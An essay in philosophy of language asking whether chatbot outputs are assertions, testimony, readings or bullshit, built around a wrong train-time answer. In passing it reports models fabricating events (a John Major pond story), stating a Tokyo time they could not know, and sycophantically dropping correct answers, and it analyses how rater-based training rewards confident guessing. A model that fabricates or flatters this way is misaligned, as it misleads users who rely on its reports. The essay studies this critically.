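# Generating language and answering for its truth: the status of text written by large language models

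## What it means to produce a sentence and to answer for it

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from very large amounts of writing, to predict and produce text. A chatbot is a product that combines such a model with instructions and tools, and is run by an operator, usually a company. Chatbots produce statements, advice and stories in the same form as people do, and philosophers disagree about the status of this text. It may be someone's assertion, something closer to an instrument's reading, another party's statement relayed by a machine, or a kind of fiction. The status matters most when the text is false, because it affects whom the reader may ask for reasons, a correction or compensation.

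### One sentence from five sources

A traveller asks when the last train leaves and receives the answer "The last train leaves at 22:10". She reaches the platform at 22:00 and finds that the last train left at 21:50.

If a station clerk gives a traveller the wrong departure time, she can go back and ask why he said it. He may explain that he read the wrong column of the timetable, or apologise, or check and find that the timetable was out of date. If he is often wrong, travellers stop asking him and his employer may step in. If the same words came from a departure board with a frozen data feed, she can call the board wrong and complain to the railway that nobody repaired it, but it would be absurd to ask the board for its reasons. If a character in a novel says the same words, a reader who plans a journey by them has misunderstood what novels are for and has no grounds for complaint against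 the novelist.

Chatbots are harder to classify. The railway's own chatbot appears on the railway's website under the railway's name. No employee wrote or checked the sentence about the 22:10, yet the railway put the chatbot there to answer such questions. A general chatbot belongs to a technology company unconnected with trains, and the traveller could as easily have asked it for a poem. If she types that the answer was wrong, either chatbot will probably apologise and give another time, which makes it look more like the clerk than the board. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, stress that chatbots defend, explain and retract their outputs far more than thermometers, clocks and recorded messages can. But they also note that somebody composed the recorded warning to mind the gap, whereas an algorithm generates a chatbot's sentences with no direct human involvement.

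### How a language model produces the sentence

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the standard conversion, a token *i* with score *z_i* receives the probability

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T*, the "temperature", controls how far the highest scores dominate. Take the traveller's question followed by the words "The last train leaves at". The model might give "22" a probability of 0.45, "23" a probability of 0.30 and "21" a probability of 0.10, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (the numbers are only an illustration). The software then chooses one token, either the most probable or one from a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It adds that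 token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until a token comes up that marks the end. With a random draw, the same question can yield 22:10 on one occasion and 23:05 on another.

The scores depend on the model's numerical parameters, which training sets. In the initial training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. A model with only this training doesn't reliably answer questions. After "When does the last train leave?" it may well add a second question, since phrase books and exercise sheets contain long runs of questions. A further stage of training, called fine-tuning, makes it answer. Developers typically train the model on examples of good answers and then reward the outputs that people or automatic checkers rate highly,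 which makes similar outputs more probable.

No separate step in the generating cycle checks the finished sentence against the railway's timetable. The timetable can still influence the sentence, either through old text in the training data or through a tool that looks up current departures and adds them to the text the model works from. A railway would have good reason to give its chatbot such a tool. A general chatbot may search the web for the time or rely on its training alone, and the traveller cannot always tell which.

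### Uttering words and performing an act

An account of the mechanism explains how the words come about, but it does not settle whether anyone has done anything in producing them, in the sense in which the clerk informed the traveller of something. The usual vocabulary for this question comes from J. L. Austin, the philosopher who founded the general theory of speech acts, the things people do in speaking. In *How To Do Things with Words*, Austin pointed out that a person can utter the words of a bet without betting, for example by announcing the bet after the race is over.

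Austin called saying something with a certain meaning a locutionary act. In saying it, a speaker normally also performs an illocutionary act, such as stating, asking, warning or promising. The speaker may also perform a perlocutionary act, which is to bring about an effect by saying it, such as convincing or frightening the hearer. The clerk's locutionary act is to say his sentence, using "the last train" to refer to tonight's last train from this station. His illocutionary act is to inform the traveller of the time, though he could have warned her with the same words and a glance at the clock. The perlocutionary effect is that she lingers over dinner.

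The distinction matters here because the departure board can affect the traveller's dinner plans in the same way as the clerk, so we cannot tell from what a hearer goes on to believe and do whether anyone stated anything. Austin also treated a speaker's commitment, such as the obligation a promise creates, as part of the illocutionary act rather than one of its effects. If the clerk took on a commitment by speaking, he did so in making the statement, and he would have done so even if the traveller had ignored him.

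Austin thought that a monkey that makes a noise indistinguishable from "go" has not uttered the word "go", so the right sound or shape is not enough even for the lower levels of speech. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot is in the monkey's position. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, defend a view that would put it there, while Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, replies that maps and diagrams have content although they too lack minds and intentions. Austin also set aside words on a stage or in a poem as "parasitic" on normal language, which would cover the novel too. He separated an act that fails altogether, such as a wedding at sea that the purser conducts in place of the captain, from an act that succeeds but is insincere. A lying promise is still a promise, and a clerk who lies about the train has still made a statement. Since lying requires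 making a statement, a chatbot that lacks whatever it takes to make one would not be lying when it produced a false sentence.

People often overlook this point in everyday reports of a chatbot's output. Writing that the chatbot said *that* the last train leaves at 22:10 already credits it, on Austin's analysis, with using the words to mean and refer to something, whereas writing that it produced the words "The last train leaves at 22:10" only reproduces a string.

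### Assertion, testimony and Peirce's oath

The illocutionary act most at issue is assertion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines as the act of claiming that something is the case. Asserting something takes more than uttering a sentence that can be true or false. Someone who remarks "If the last train leaves at 22:10, we have time for dinner" says the words "the last train leaves at 22:10" without asserting them. A common gloss, which will serve as a working definition, is that the asserter presents a claim as true. But *Assertion* points out that an obsolete label on a bottle also presents something as true, in a thin sense, and nobody would call the label an asserter. The frozen departure board resembles the label. Many philosophers look for the missing element in norms of assertion, which are rules on when one may assert something.

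In philosophy, testimony means telling someone, in court or anywhere else, that something is so, in a way that can give them reason to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a visitor to a new country who asks a stranger on the street for directions and learns that the hotel is three blocks away. Theories of testimony differ on whether the visitor needs independent grounds for trusting the stranger.

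Assertion and testimony usually go together, but either may occur alone. In an example from the *Assertion* entry, Bill says that the station is closed, not knowing that Lisa has left the room. He has asserted it but has not told her. Conversely, Goldberg (2010), in *Assertion, Testimony, and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, argues that not all testimony involves assertion, and Graham, in *Testimony as Speech Act, Testimony as Source*, holds that the word "testimony" covers more than one category of speech act. Showing that chatbots cannot assert would therefore not settle whether the traveller could treat the sentence as testimony.

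Charles Sanders Peirce, the American pragmatist, held that a speaker who asserts a proposition takes responsibility for its truth. His remarks on assertion are scattered over some four decades, and Boyd and Heney assemble them into a theory in *Rascals, Triflers, and Pragmatists*. For Peirce, weathervanes, maps and diagrams can all count as propositions because they convey information that is true or false. By that standard, the departure board displays a proposition too. Asserting a proposition requires more. In a fragment of 1908, Peirce described a man who swears an oath before a magistrate and will suffer real effects if what he has sworn proves untrue. He then claimed that the same ingredient, "the assuming of responsibility", is present in every genuine assertion.

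Peirce argues that an asserter tries to make the hearer believe something, and must therefore supply a reason for believing it. The hearer would have no such reason if the speaker could lie without losing esteem or anything else the speaker wished to keep, so an asserter must have something at stake. Peirce contrasts assertion with the polite formula "I am perfectly delighted to see you", which nobody relies on because nobody punishes its falsehood. Boyd and Heney draw four conditions for assertion from this account: a speaker and a hearer, actual or possible; a proposition; the speaker's own compulsion to accept it, together with an effort to pass that compulsion on; and, as a consequence, responsibility for its truth.

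The step about the hearer's reasons is open to challenge, because people believe thermometers, which have nothing to lose, on the basis of their good record. A defender of Peirce can reply that a record is evidence about a device, whereas a speaker's word gives the hearer a guarantee. Each point seems right about its own case, and much of the argument over chatbots is about which one applies to a machine that produces sentences in the form of a guarantee.

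### Causing, answering and making good

The question "Who is responsible for the traveller's missed train?" can have at least three meanings. The first is what caused the falsehood, and the frozen data feed is a good answer to that. The second is who is answerable for the statement, meaning who can properly be asked "How do you know that?" and must then give grounds or withdraw it. The third is who is liable to make the loss good, for example by paying for a taxi, or paying damages where the law requires them.

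Causing an error, being open to challenge about it and paying for its consequences can each occur without the others. A clerk who reads out a misprint did not cause the error, but the traveller may still challenge him. The philosopher John MacFarlane, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows such a speaker to pass the challenge on to whoever's word he relied on. A railway that refunds every stranded passenger may pay even when no one has made a false statement. A child who gives a stranger the wrong time may have to explain herself, though nobody would expect her to compensate him.

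Peirce linked answering for a claim with being penalized for it. He wrote that the asserter becomes "liable to the penalties of the social law", or at least of the moral law, if the proposition is untrue and there is no sufficient excuse. William Alston later described the speaker as knowingly open to blame if the claim is false. Robert Brandom and MacFarlane instead emphasized the speaker's obligation to defend the claim or take it back.

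A chatbot can do some of what an answerable speaker does. Leighton discusses a model's output "The capital of France is Paris", a case much like the train sentence, and distinguishes responsiveness to norms from ownership of them. A responsive system adjusts and repairs its output when corrected. Ownership means treating one's claims as commitments for which others can hold one accountable. Leighton holds that language models have responsiveness but not ownership. On this view, when the traveller complains and the chatbot produces "I'm sorry, the last train was at 21:50", it has repaired its output but has not answered for what it said.

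### The possible verdicts and their order

The literature contains several positions between the view that chatbots assert and the view that they do not. Williams and Bayne propose "proto-assertion", a category for speakers who have only some of an asserter's features, or have them in a limited form, such as a toddler who answers a question with "zoo!" after a day out. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe and links the study of chatbots to that of scientific instruments. In *proxy assertion*, one party makes a statement through another, as a company does through a spokesperson. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents the less comfortable possibility that talking with a chatbot creates the entitlements of a conversation, but nobody fits the role of the speaker who owes them.

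| Verdict on the chatbot's sentence | Closest comparison | What the traveller could do once it proves false |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless string | The monkey's "go" | Stop reading it as information |
| Instrument's reading | The departure board | Report a fault and rely on it less |
| Assertion by the chatbot | The clerk | Demand grounds or a withdrawal from the chatbot |
| Proto-assertion | The toddler's "zoo!" | Correct it, without holding it fully to account |
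| Testimony | The stranger's directions | Cite it as her reason for believing the time |
| Proxy assertion | A spokesperson's statement | Take the complaint to the party behind it |
| Make-believe or creative expression | The novel | Nothing, unless someone passed it off as fact |
| Responsibility gap | A promise with no promiser | Look for an answer that nobody owes her |

Several of these can be true at once. The sentence might be a reading as far as the chatbot is concerned and also the railway's assertion, if the railway has adopted what its chatbot produces.

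The tests are ordered by what each verdict presupposes. The first test is whether the text is there because it represents how things are, as the board's display is. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, make such a function one of two requirements for assertion, and a reading needs it as well. A sentence that passes may still be only a reading, so the test for assertion comes next. It adds Butlin and Viebahn's other requirement, that those who deal with the speaker can sanction it. Testimony needs separate treatment, for Goldberg's reason. If the chatbot does not speak for itself, a person or company may be speaking through it, and the railway's chatbot and the general one may well differ in this. Stories and poems need their own test, since a false sentence in a story need not be a fault. The practical questions follow: what a party must be like to answer for the truth of the sentence,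 whom the law obliges to pay, and how a person who passes the sentence on can vouch for it.

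## Whether a model's text is produced in order to be true

Butlin and Viebahn's first requirement for assertion is that a system produce outputs with a "descriptive function". An output has this function if it exists because it represents how things are, even if it fails to do so on a particular occasion. The times on a departure board have a descriptive function even when a frozen data feed makes them wrong. A crack in the plaster that happened to look like "21:50" would not have one, even if it matched the timetable. Whether a chatbot meets the requirement depends largely on what its training rewarded.

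### What training rewards

In next-word training, the model's penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next in the training text. Suppose a railway has moved its last train from 22:10 to 21:50, but many web pages still give the old time. In the training text, "The last train leaves at" is followed by 22:10 in 70% of cases and by 21:50 in 30%. (These figures are invented, and they treat each time as a single token.) A model that gives 0.7 to 22:10 and 0.3 to 21:50 has an average penalty of about 0.61. A model that gives 0.9 to the correct time and 0.1 to the old one has an average penalty of about 1.64, so training would shift its probabilities away from the correct time and towards the proportions in the text.

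Writers get most things right, so the probable continuation of a text is often true. But next-word training rewards a model for predicting common mistakes as much as for predicting common truths. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that models without fine-tuning fail their first requirement. Williams and Bayne restate the point by saying that such a model's outputs might function merely to be statistically probable.

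Fine-tuning can change this. Butlin and Viebahn allow that a model may meet the requirement if developers have fine-tuned it for "correctness" or "groundedness" (roughly, being right or keeping to what a source supports). *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a parallel argument about a model's internal states. After next-word training alone, a state might represent something even though truth is not part of the standard for its correctness. If fine-tuning then selects states because they contribute to truthful answers, truth becomes part of that standard, and the model could have beliefs. Both arguments depend on what developers actually select for.

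Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, notes that "post-training" covers two different kinds of reward. One depends on the approval of human raters. The other comes from a checker, such as a set of software tests, a proof verifier, or the result of running code. Suppose the traveller could be told either "The last train leaves at 22:10" or "I can't see tonight's departures, so please check the board". A rater without a timetable may well prefer the first reply because it is clear and answers the question. A checker with the current timetable would mark it wrong. Rewarding the checker's choices therefore favours text that informs the reader, while rewarding the rater's favours text that looks informative.

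According to Reynolds, raters can also push a model towards truth, but only if they check records, tool results or the outcomes of actions before they judge. Otherwise the model may learn very precisely what the raters like. Reynolds treats sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, as accurate tracking of the wrong target.

The fact that developers fine-tuned a chatbot therefore doesn't show that its sentences have a descriptive function. A checker also covers only some subjects, and it isn't obvious that rewards for correct arithmetic give a descriptive function to sentences about trains. A defender could reply that the model acquires a general disposition to answer correctly, even on new subjects. Whether it does is an empirical question for each model, so Butlin and Viebahn seem about right to say only that fine-tuned models may produce text with this function.

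### The dispute over bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech that is indifferent to truth. A typical case is a visiting politician who says that the people make this town wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. Frankfurt considered bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying, because a liar must pay attention to the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter ignores it. Bullshit need not be false, but in a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt wrote that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to in speaking.

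In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply the concept to ChatGPT and similar programs. They argue that these programs cannot be concerned with truth and that their designers built them to produce text that looks as if it could be true. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is trying to do, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They hold that the programs' outputs are at least soft bullshit, and they prefer this term to "lies" and "hallucinations" partly because descriptions of a new technology influence policymakers and the public.

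Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees that there is a resemblance but doubts that Frankfurt's concept transfers so easily. Hicks and colleagues count a speaker as indifferent to truth if it lacks any attitude to truth, so a mindless program automatically qualifies. One could object that indifference is itself an attitude. Fisher grants their definition but adds that a bullshitter has to say something, which on the standard view requires intentions. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", but it isn't bullshitting because it isn't saying anything.

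Fisher replaces the speaker's attitude with a feature of the process. She defines *mindless bullshitting* as issuing propositional content in response to a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed whether that content is true. Unconstrained next-word generation fits this definition. A system that retrieves its answer from an external source, or checks a draft against one before showing it, doesn't fit, even if the source is poor and the answer false. So if the railway's chatbot takes 22:10 from an outdated file, it is wrong but has not bullshitted, whereas a general chatbot that produces the correct 21:50 from its training alone has bullshitted.

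In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT described one, including details such as photographers and a good-natured smile. A month later, ChatGPT replied to the same prompt that no such incident was on record. Fisher adds that other users still got false accounts from similar prompts, so the episode illustrates what a check could do but is not evidence of a lasting improvement.

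Her definition would count answers from memory as bullshit. But an experienced clerk can give the time of the last train without looking it up, and nobody calls that bullshit, because the way he learned the time depended on its being correct. If fine-tuning against a checker does something similar for a model, then answering without a check does not by itself show a disregard for truth.

The fullest rebuttal of Hicks and colleagues, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025), argues that their case has implausible implications and that earlier replies, including Fisher's, did not fully answer it on its own terms. A shorter article for a general audience, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025), gives two main reasons for rejecting their view. First, Frankfurt's bullshitter disregards truth in pursuit of an ulterior motive, and chatbots have no truth-threatening motives of their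 own. Indifference to truth is not enough, since someone rehearsing a play is indifferent to the truth of the lines but is hardly bullshitting. Second, a model can track truth indirectly, as a compass helps us find geographic north although it responds only to the Earth's magnetic field. For example, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true.

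The argument from motive works better against the charge of hard bullshit than against the charge of soft bullshit. Hicks and colleagues define soft bullshit without any intent to mislead, so they can agree that chatbots have no motives and keep their conclusion, though they lose some of the moral force of Frankfurt's word. The compass comparison is a good answer to the claim that a model's outputs bear no relation to truth, but it doesn't by itself show that those outputs have the function of describing the world. A compass reading has the function of representing direction because people make and carry compasses to find north. Next-word training uses the link between what is probable and what is true, but does not select for that link.

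Routledge's journal article also draws on philosophical work about how artefacts get their functions from design and use. On such a view, how a model is deployed could matter as much as how it is trained. If a railway installs a chatbot to tell passengers train times, it may give the chatbot's answers that function, much as it does with a departure board.

Hicks and colleagues make the general claim that these programs produce bullshit because of how they work. This fits models trained only to predict the next word. It is hard to maintain where developers reward answers that a checker has found correct, because the truth of those answers is then part of why the model produces text like them. The claim still holds in a narrower case, where developers reward approval and the raters can't tell a true answer on a subject from a plausible false one. Truth then makes no difference to what the model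 learns about that subject.

### Why a model guesses

DeVilling (2025) states the narrower claim most boldly in *The Polite Liar*, a single-author preprint about reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this form of fine-tuning, a model learns to produce the outputs that raters prefer. DeVilling argues that raters favour comprehensive, confident replies and penalize admissions of ignorance, which creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning that making an answer truer would not raise its reward. In one of DeVilling's examples, from October 2024, a commercial model gave the current time in Tokyo to the minute, then withdrew it when the user pointed out that the model had no access to a clock.

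"No gradient" is too strong as a general description. Raters usually mark down a falsehood when they recognize it, so the pressure towards truth vanishes only on questions where they can't tell whether the answer is true. The phrase doesn't fit rewards from a checker at all, but those rewards have a different fault, which depends on how the checker scores "I don't know".

Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that is 20% confident that the last train leaves at 22:10 can expect 0.2 points for giving that time and 0 for answering "I don't know". Any chance of being right gives a higher expected score than "I don't know", so this marking teaches a model to guess, as it would teach a student who sat many such exams.

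A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t lies between 0 and 1, and let "I don't know" still earn 0. A model with confidence p in its answer can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for giving it. This is zero when p equals t and positive when p is greater, so answering pays only above a confidence of t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At a confidence of 0.2, the expected score is 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. At 0.8 it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2.

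| Confidence in the answer | Expected score, right-or-wrong marking | Expected score, errors cost 3 points | Better choice when errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.2 | "I don't know" |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | "I don't know" |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.2 | Answer |

The right value of t depends on how serious a mistake would be. At 0.75, one wrong answer cancels three correct ones, which may be reasonable for a question about when the last train leaves and too strict for a pub quiz.

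This argument also bears on the charge of bullshit. A student who guesses in an exam isn't indifferent to truth, since she wants the correct answer and gains marks only by finding it. Her fault, if she has one, is writing a guess in the same form as an answer she knows. A model trained under right-or-wrong marking may be similar. Its answers may well have a descriptive function, because training rewarded true ones, but it will word a guess with a 20% chance of being right as firmly as a near-certainty.

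DeVilling makes a related point about calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. DeVilling imagines a model that gets 35 of 50 such answers right but words every one as "The answer is X". The model's confidence is accurate, but its wording misleads the reader. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, those 50 answers would score 35 − 45 = −10, while 50 admissions of ignorance would score 0. DeVilling would prefer the wording to match the confidence, with plain statements above 90%, a qualification between 60% and 80%, and an open admission of uncertainty below 60%.

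A single accuracy figure can therefore leave out most of what a reader needs to know. Two chatbots, for example, might each be asked 100 questions about departure times. Chatbot A answers all of them and gets 80 right. Chatbot B answers 75, gets 72 right and declines the other 25. A has the higher accuracy, 80% against 72%, but it gives 20 travellers the wrong time, while B gives 3 the wrong time. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 3, A would score 20 and B would score 63. B's abstention rate, the share of questions it declines, is 25%. Its error rate is 3% of all the questions or 4% of those it answered, so anyone comparing published error rates has to check which measure the tester used.

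### Honesty as a written rule

Developers can also write down principles for a model and train it to follow them. DeVilling mentions Constitutional AI, a method of this kind that the AI company Anthropic described in 2022. Its principles included truthfulness, but according to DeVilling the human preference data still gave priority to helpfulness and harmlessness. A written rule describes what the developer hopes for, but it affects the function of a model's text only to the extent that training or later checks enforce it.

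Users often ask for text that isn't meant to be taken as true, so a rule against false statements also has to separate sincere statements from performative ones. Sincere statements are offered as information, while performative ones include the lines of a character. Fisher holds that an output can be assessed as true or false when it responds to a fact-seeking prompt, but not when the user has asked for fiction. Williams and Bayne note that it is natural to describe a chatbot's switch between sincere and performative statements as a change of speech act. They add that researchers who worry about "hallucination" already assume that some outputs present things as facts and others do not.

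A user's request doesn't always show whether the reply is supposed to be true. A traveller might ask the chatbot to play a stationmaster of the 1950s and then, without ending the game, ask when the last train leaves. She may want a period detail or the departure time of a real train she needs to catch. A careful human player would step out of the role to ask which she meant, and a sensible rule would require the chatbot to do the same.

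### Shaped by true text, corrected by facts

Even if developers reward a model for accuracy on every relevant subject, the rewards stop when training stops, and the railway may change its timetable the following week. Reynolds therefore argues that we should separate the influence of past corrections from the capacity to detect and repair a new mistake. He calls an output "answerable" to a fact if a mismatch between the two can affect what the system produces or accepts. This is a causal relation, which a thermometer can have to the temperature, and it differs from the sense in which a clerk is answerable for his statement.

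Railway staff have corrected timetables for generations, whenever passengers and crews found mistakes, and the text that a model learns from reflects those corrections. Reynolds calls what the model inherits from them "derivative answerability". It requires that the effects of corrections made against the facts survive training. Training on human writing is not enough, because a large body of propaganda can shape a model as persistently as a scientific literature does, even though its writers revised it to suit an audience or a party.

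The inheritance can be rich. Reynolds discusses Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had developed an internal representation of the board, and that changing this representation changed the moves it predicted. But the moves in a game of Othello completely determine the position, whereas no amount of old text determines tonight's departures. Reynolds expects the inheritance to be strong where dense, stable text is a good guide to the facts, and weak for recent events, local conditions and obscure details.

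A model can be shaped by true text without being corrected by the facts. If it learned the 22:10 departure when that was correct, it will keep producing it after the timetable changes, because nothing connects the new timetable to the model. Rewards from a checker don't change this. Reynolds remarks that a model that learned arithmetic against a checker still can't determine whether today's figure is right.

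A tool that looks up current departures supplies the missing connection, but the connection may exist in name only. The tool may search an outdated index, return half of a record, or find a passage whose wording resembles the question and whose content doesn't answer it. Reynolds reserves the term "corrective control" for systems that meet five conditions. For the railway's chatbot, they would come to this:

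- Tonight's timetable reaches the system.
- The system can register that a draft answer of 22:10 disagrees with it.
- The check does not merely repeat the error behind the draft, as it would if both relied on the same old file.
- The mismatch is specific enough to show what needs changing.
- The answer changes in time for the traveller to use it.

Some popular remedies do not meet the requirement of an independent check. In "self-consistency" prompting, a model answers the same question several times and the system keeps the most common answer. If a model gives the old 22:10 on 70% of independent tries, a majority vote over eleven tries will return 22:10 about 92% of the time. The vote makes the system more likely to return the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is true. A second model used as a checker may have the same weakness if it shares the first one's errors. Reynolds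 would measure how often the checker repeats the generator's mistakes and how often it interferes with correct answers.

The traveller can correct the chatbot herself by typing that the last train left at 21:50. If the chatbot then revises its answer, the system has had corrective control for that conversation. Unless the system stores the correction and loads it later, the chatbot will still tell the next traveller that the last train leaves at 22:10.

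On Reynolds's account, the trouble with a false answer about the train is that the relevant fact had no way into the process, and the remedy is to build one. Hicks and colleagues instead blame a lack of concern for truth. An advantage of Reynolds's diagnosis is that it predicts which remedy will help with which questions. He proposes testing it on medical questions, where he expects access to records to improve mainly answers about guidelines, and a measuring tool to improve mainly answers about a particular patient. If access to records improved both kinds of answer by similar amounts, that would count against his distinctions. He hasn't yet tried the test on real systems, and he concedes that a simpler account, based only on how much relevant information a system has, could predict the same pattern. His basic distinction doesn't depend on the outcome, because the way a text-only model is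 built already shows that a new timetable cannot reach it.

### Why aiming at truth is not answering for it

One of Reynolds's examples is a thermometer connected to a monitor that compares it with an independent standard and raises an alert when it drifts. If the staff act on the alerts, the system meets every condition this section has set for a chatbot, because its readings are meant to represent the temperature and new errors lead to repairs. But when a reading is wrong, it would be absurd to ask the thermometer for its grounds, just as it would be with the departure board.

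Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, argues that models may refer successfully to things in the world and still produce false or unstable propositions, and shifts the discussion from reference to assertion, commitment and accountability. Butlin and Viebahn's second requirement, the possibility of sanctions, also concerns accountability. A chatbot fine-tuned for correctness may meet their first requirement but not this one. If the railway's chatbot had a live timetable and an independent check, it would leave far fewer passengers stranded. A passenger who was stranded anyway could report the fault, but she would still not know whether anyone had vouched for what the chatbot told her about the train.

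## Whether a model's statements are assertions

A live timetable would make the railway's chatbot more accurate, but it would not be enough to make the chatbot's statements assertions. A departure board can have a live timetable too, and nobody thinks the board asserts anything. The clerk does assert that the last train leaves at 22:10. If the chatbot also asserts it, the chatbot must share something with the clerk that the board lacks. Philosophers have proposed that this could be understanding, beliefs and intentions, a grasp of other people's minds, or being subject to norms.

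Williams and Bayne use "Thesis of Chatbot Assertion" for the view that chatbots are the kind of thing that can assert, and that some of what current chatbots produce is assertion. They give three reasons to take the thesis seriously but don't ultimately accept it.

### Function, modes and behaviour

Chatbots seem to have the function of informing people. Butlin and Viebahn look for this function in fine-tuning. Williams and Bayne add that people keep using chatbots because the answers are informative often enough, which helps to explain why chatbots continue to exist. A railway, for example, would switch off a chatbot that never gave a useful departure time. Several standard accounts define assertion by such a link to truth, for instance as speech that aims at truth or has the function of giving hearers true beliefs. But the departure board has the same link, so function alone can't establish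 that chatbots make assertions.

The departure board only lists trains, whereas a chatbot can also ask which station the traveller means, recommend an earlier train, warn her about engineering work or play a stationmaster. If these are different speech acts, as Williams and Bayne suggest, it is hard to deny that the chatbot also makes statements. A sceptic can answer that an anthology also contains warnings, questions and stories, but its authors performed those acts, not the anthology. The same might be true of a model that has learned which kind of text follows which kind of request. The comparison is limited, though, because an anthology can't switch from one kind of text to another in response to its reader.

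The remaining reason is that chatbots behave differently from clocks and recorded messages. Listeners expect an adult who asserts something to defend it against reasonable challenges, give reasons for it, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and take it back if it turns out to be unsupported. Williams and Bayne think advanced chatbots do all of this impressively well, though far from perfectly. They think this makes the initial case for the thesis much stronger, but they don't conclude from it that a chatbot is a speaker.

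How strongly a chatbot's retractions support the view that it makes assertions depends on what triggers them. A station clerk with the current timetable will not change a correct departure time just because a passenger sounds doubtful. A sycophantic chatbot may give up a correct time as readily as a wrong one, in which case its retraction has little to do with whether the claim had support. A fair test would challenge a chatbot on both correct and incorrect answers.

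### Whether the words mean anything

Asserting a sentence seems to require understanding it, and many critics doubt that a system trained on text could understand words such as "red", "feathery" or "sad". Williams and Bayne reply that understanding comes in degrees. A blind person can partly grasp "red" by knowing what follows from calling something red, and concepts such as addition or permission depend little on the senses. Many leading systems now process images and sound as well. The train sentence is mostly about relations in time, and a chatbot that goes on to tell the traveller she can't catch the train at 22:30 has drawn the right inference from it. It is therefore plausible that the chatbot partly understands the sentence.

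Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the more radical objection that the chatbot's sentence has no meaning. They argue that words get their meaning on a particular occasion from the speaker's intentions, and that language models lack the necessary intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her listeners can see that it is a baseball bat and naturally take her to mean that, yet most people would judge that what she said was false. What she said therefore seems to depend on her intention rather than on the most sensible interpretation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and conventions differ between communities ("boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada), so a speaker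 has to follow one particular set of conventions. The intentions and beliefs this requires can be implicit. Roughly, Sita's concepts must correspond to her words, and her thoughts must explain what she says.

To support the second premise, they describe how a model processes text. The software first splits the text into tokens based on which strings occur frequently, not which units carry meaning. It then gives each token a number, so "bat" gets the same number in a text on cricket as in a text on caves. The same kind of network can also learn from brain scans or protein data, and nothing in the numbers marks them as language. When Sita is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she works out which places the names refer to, remembers where the F train goes, and says so because she believes it. They argue that a model, by contrast, has only statistics about tokens to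 draw on.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that readers supply the meaning themselves. A reader pretends that a competent speaker wrote the text and picks the interpretation most likely to teach her something. They call the result "ersatz meaning". The train sentence leaves open which day, station and destination it concerns. The clerk's intention would settle this. If nothing settles it for the chatbot, its sentence isn't even false when the train leaves at 21:50. The traveller has merely relied on her own interpretation, and it misled her.

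Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen deny that what a name refers to depends so much on the speaker's own mind. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, since Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though she knows nothing true about him, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. A model's training text also comes from such a community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. If Lucy had instead decided to call her pet aardvark "Peano", she would have been talking about the aardvark. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that models can't have even this modest intention.

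Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, whose copies have meaning even though it has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier preserves the meaning of the original, whereas a model responds only to statistical patterns. If English sentences had kept their grammar but meant something different, a model trained on the same strings would have produced the same outputs. But a copier would also print the same marks whatever they meant, so insensitivity to meaning can't be what deprives a text of meaning. The difference must be in how much a model rearranges its material, which is a matter of degree.

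The argument from tokens is also weaker than it seems. "Bat" enters the network as the same number each time, but a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, then combines each token's representation with those of the words around it. The later representations of "bat" therefore usually differ between texts on cricket and texts on caves. This doesn't show that the representations refer to bats, but it means the network can distinguish the two senses.

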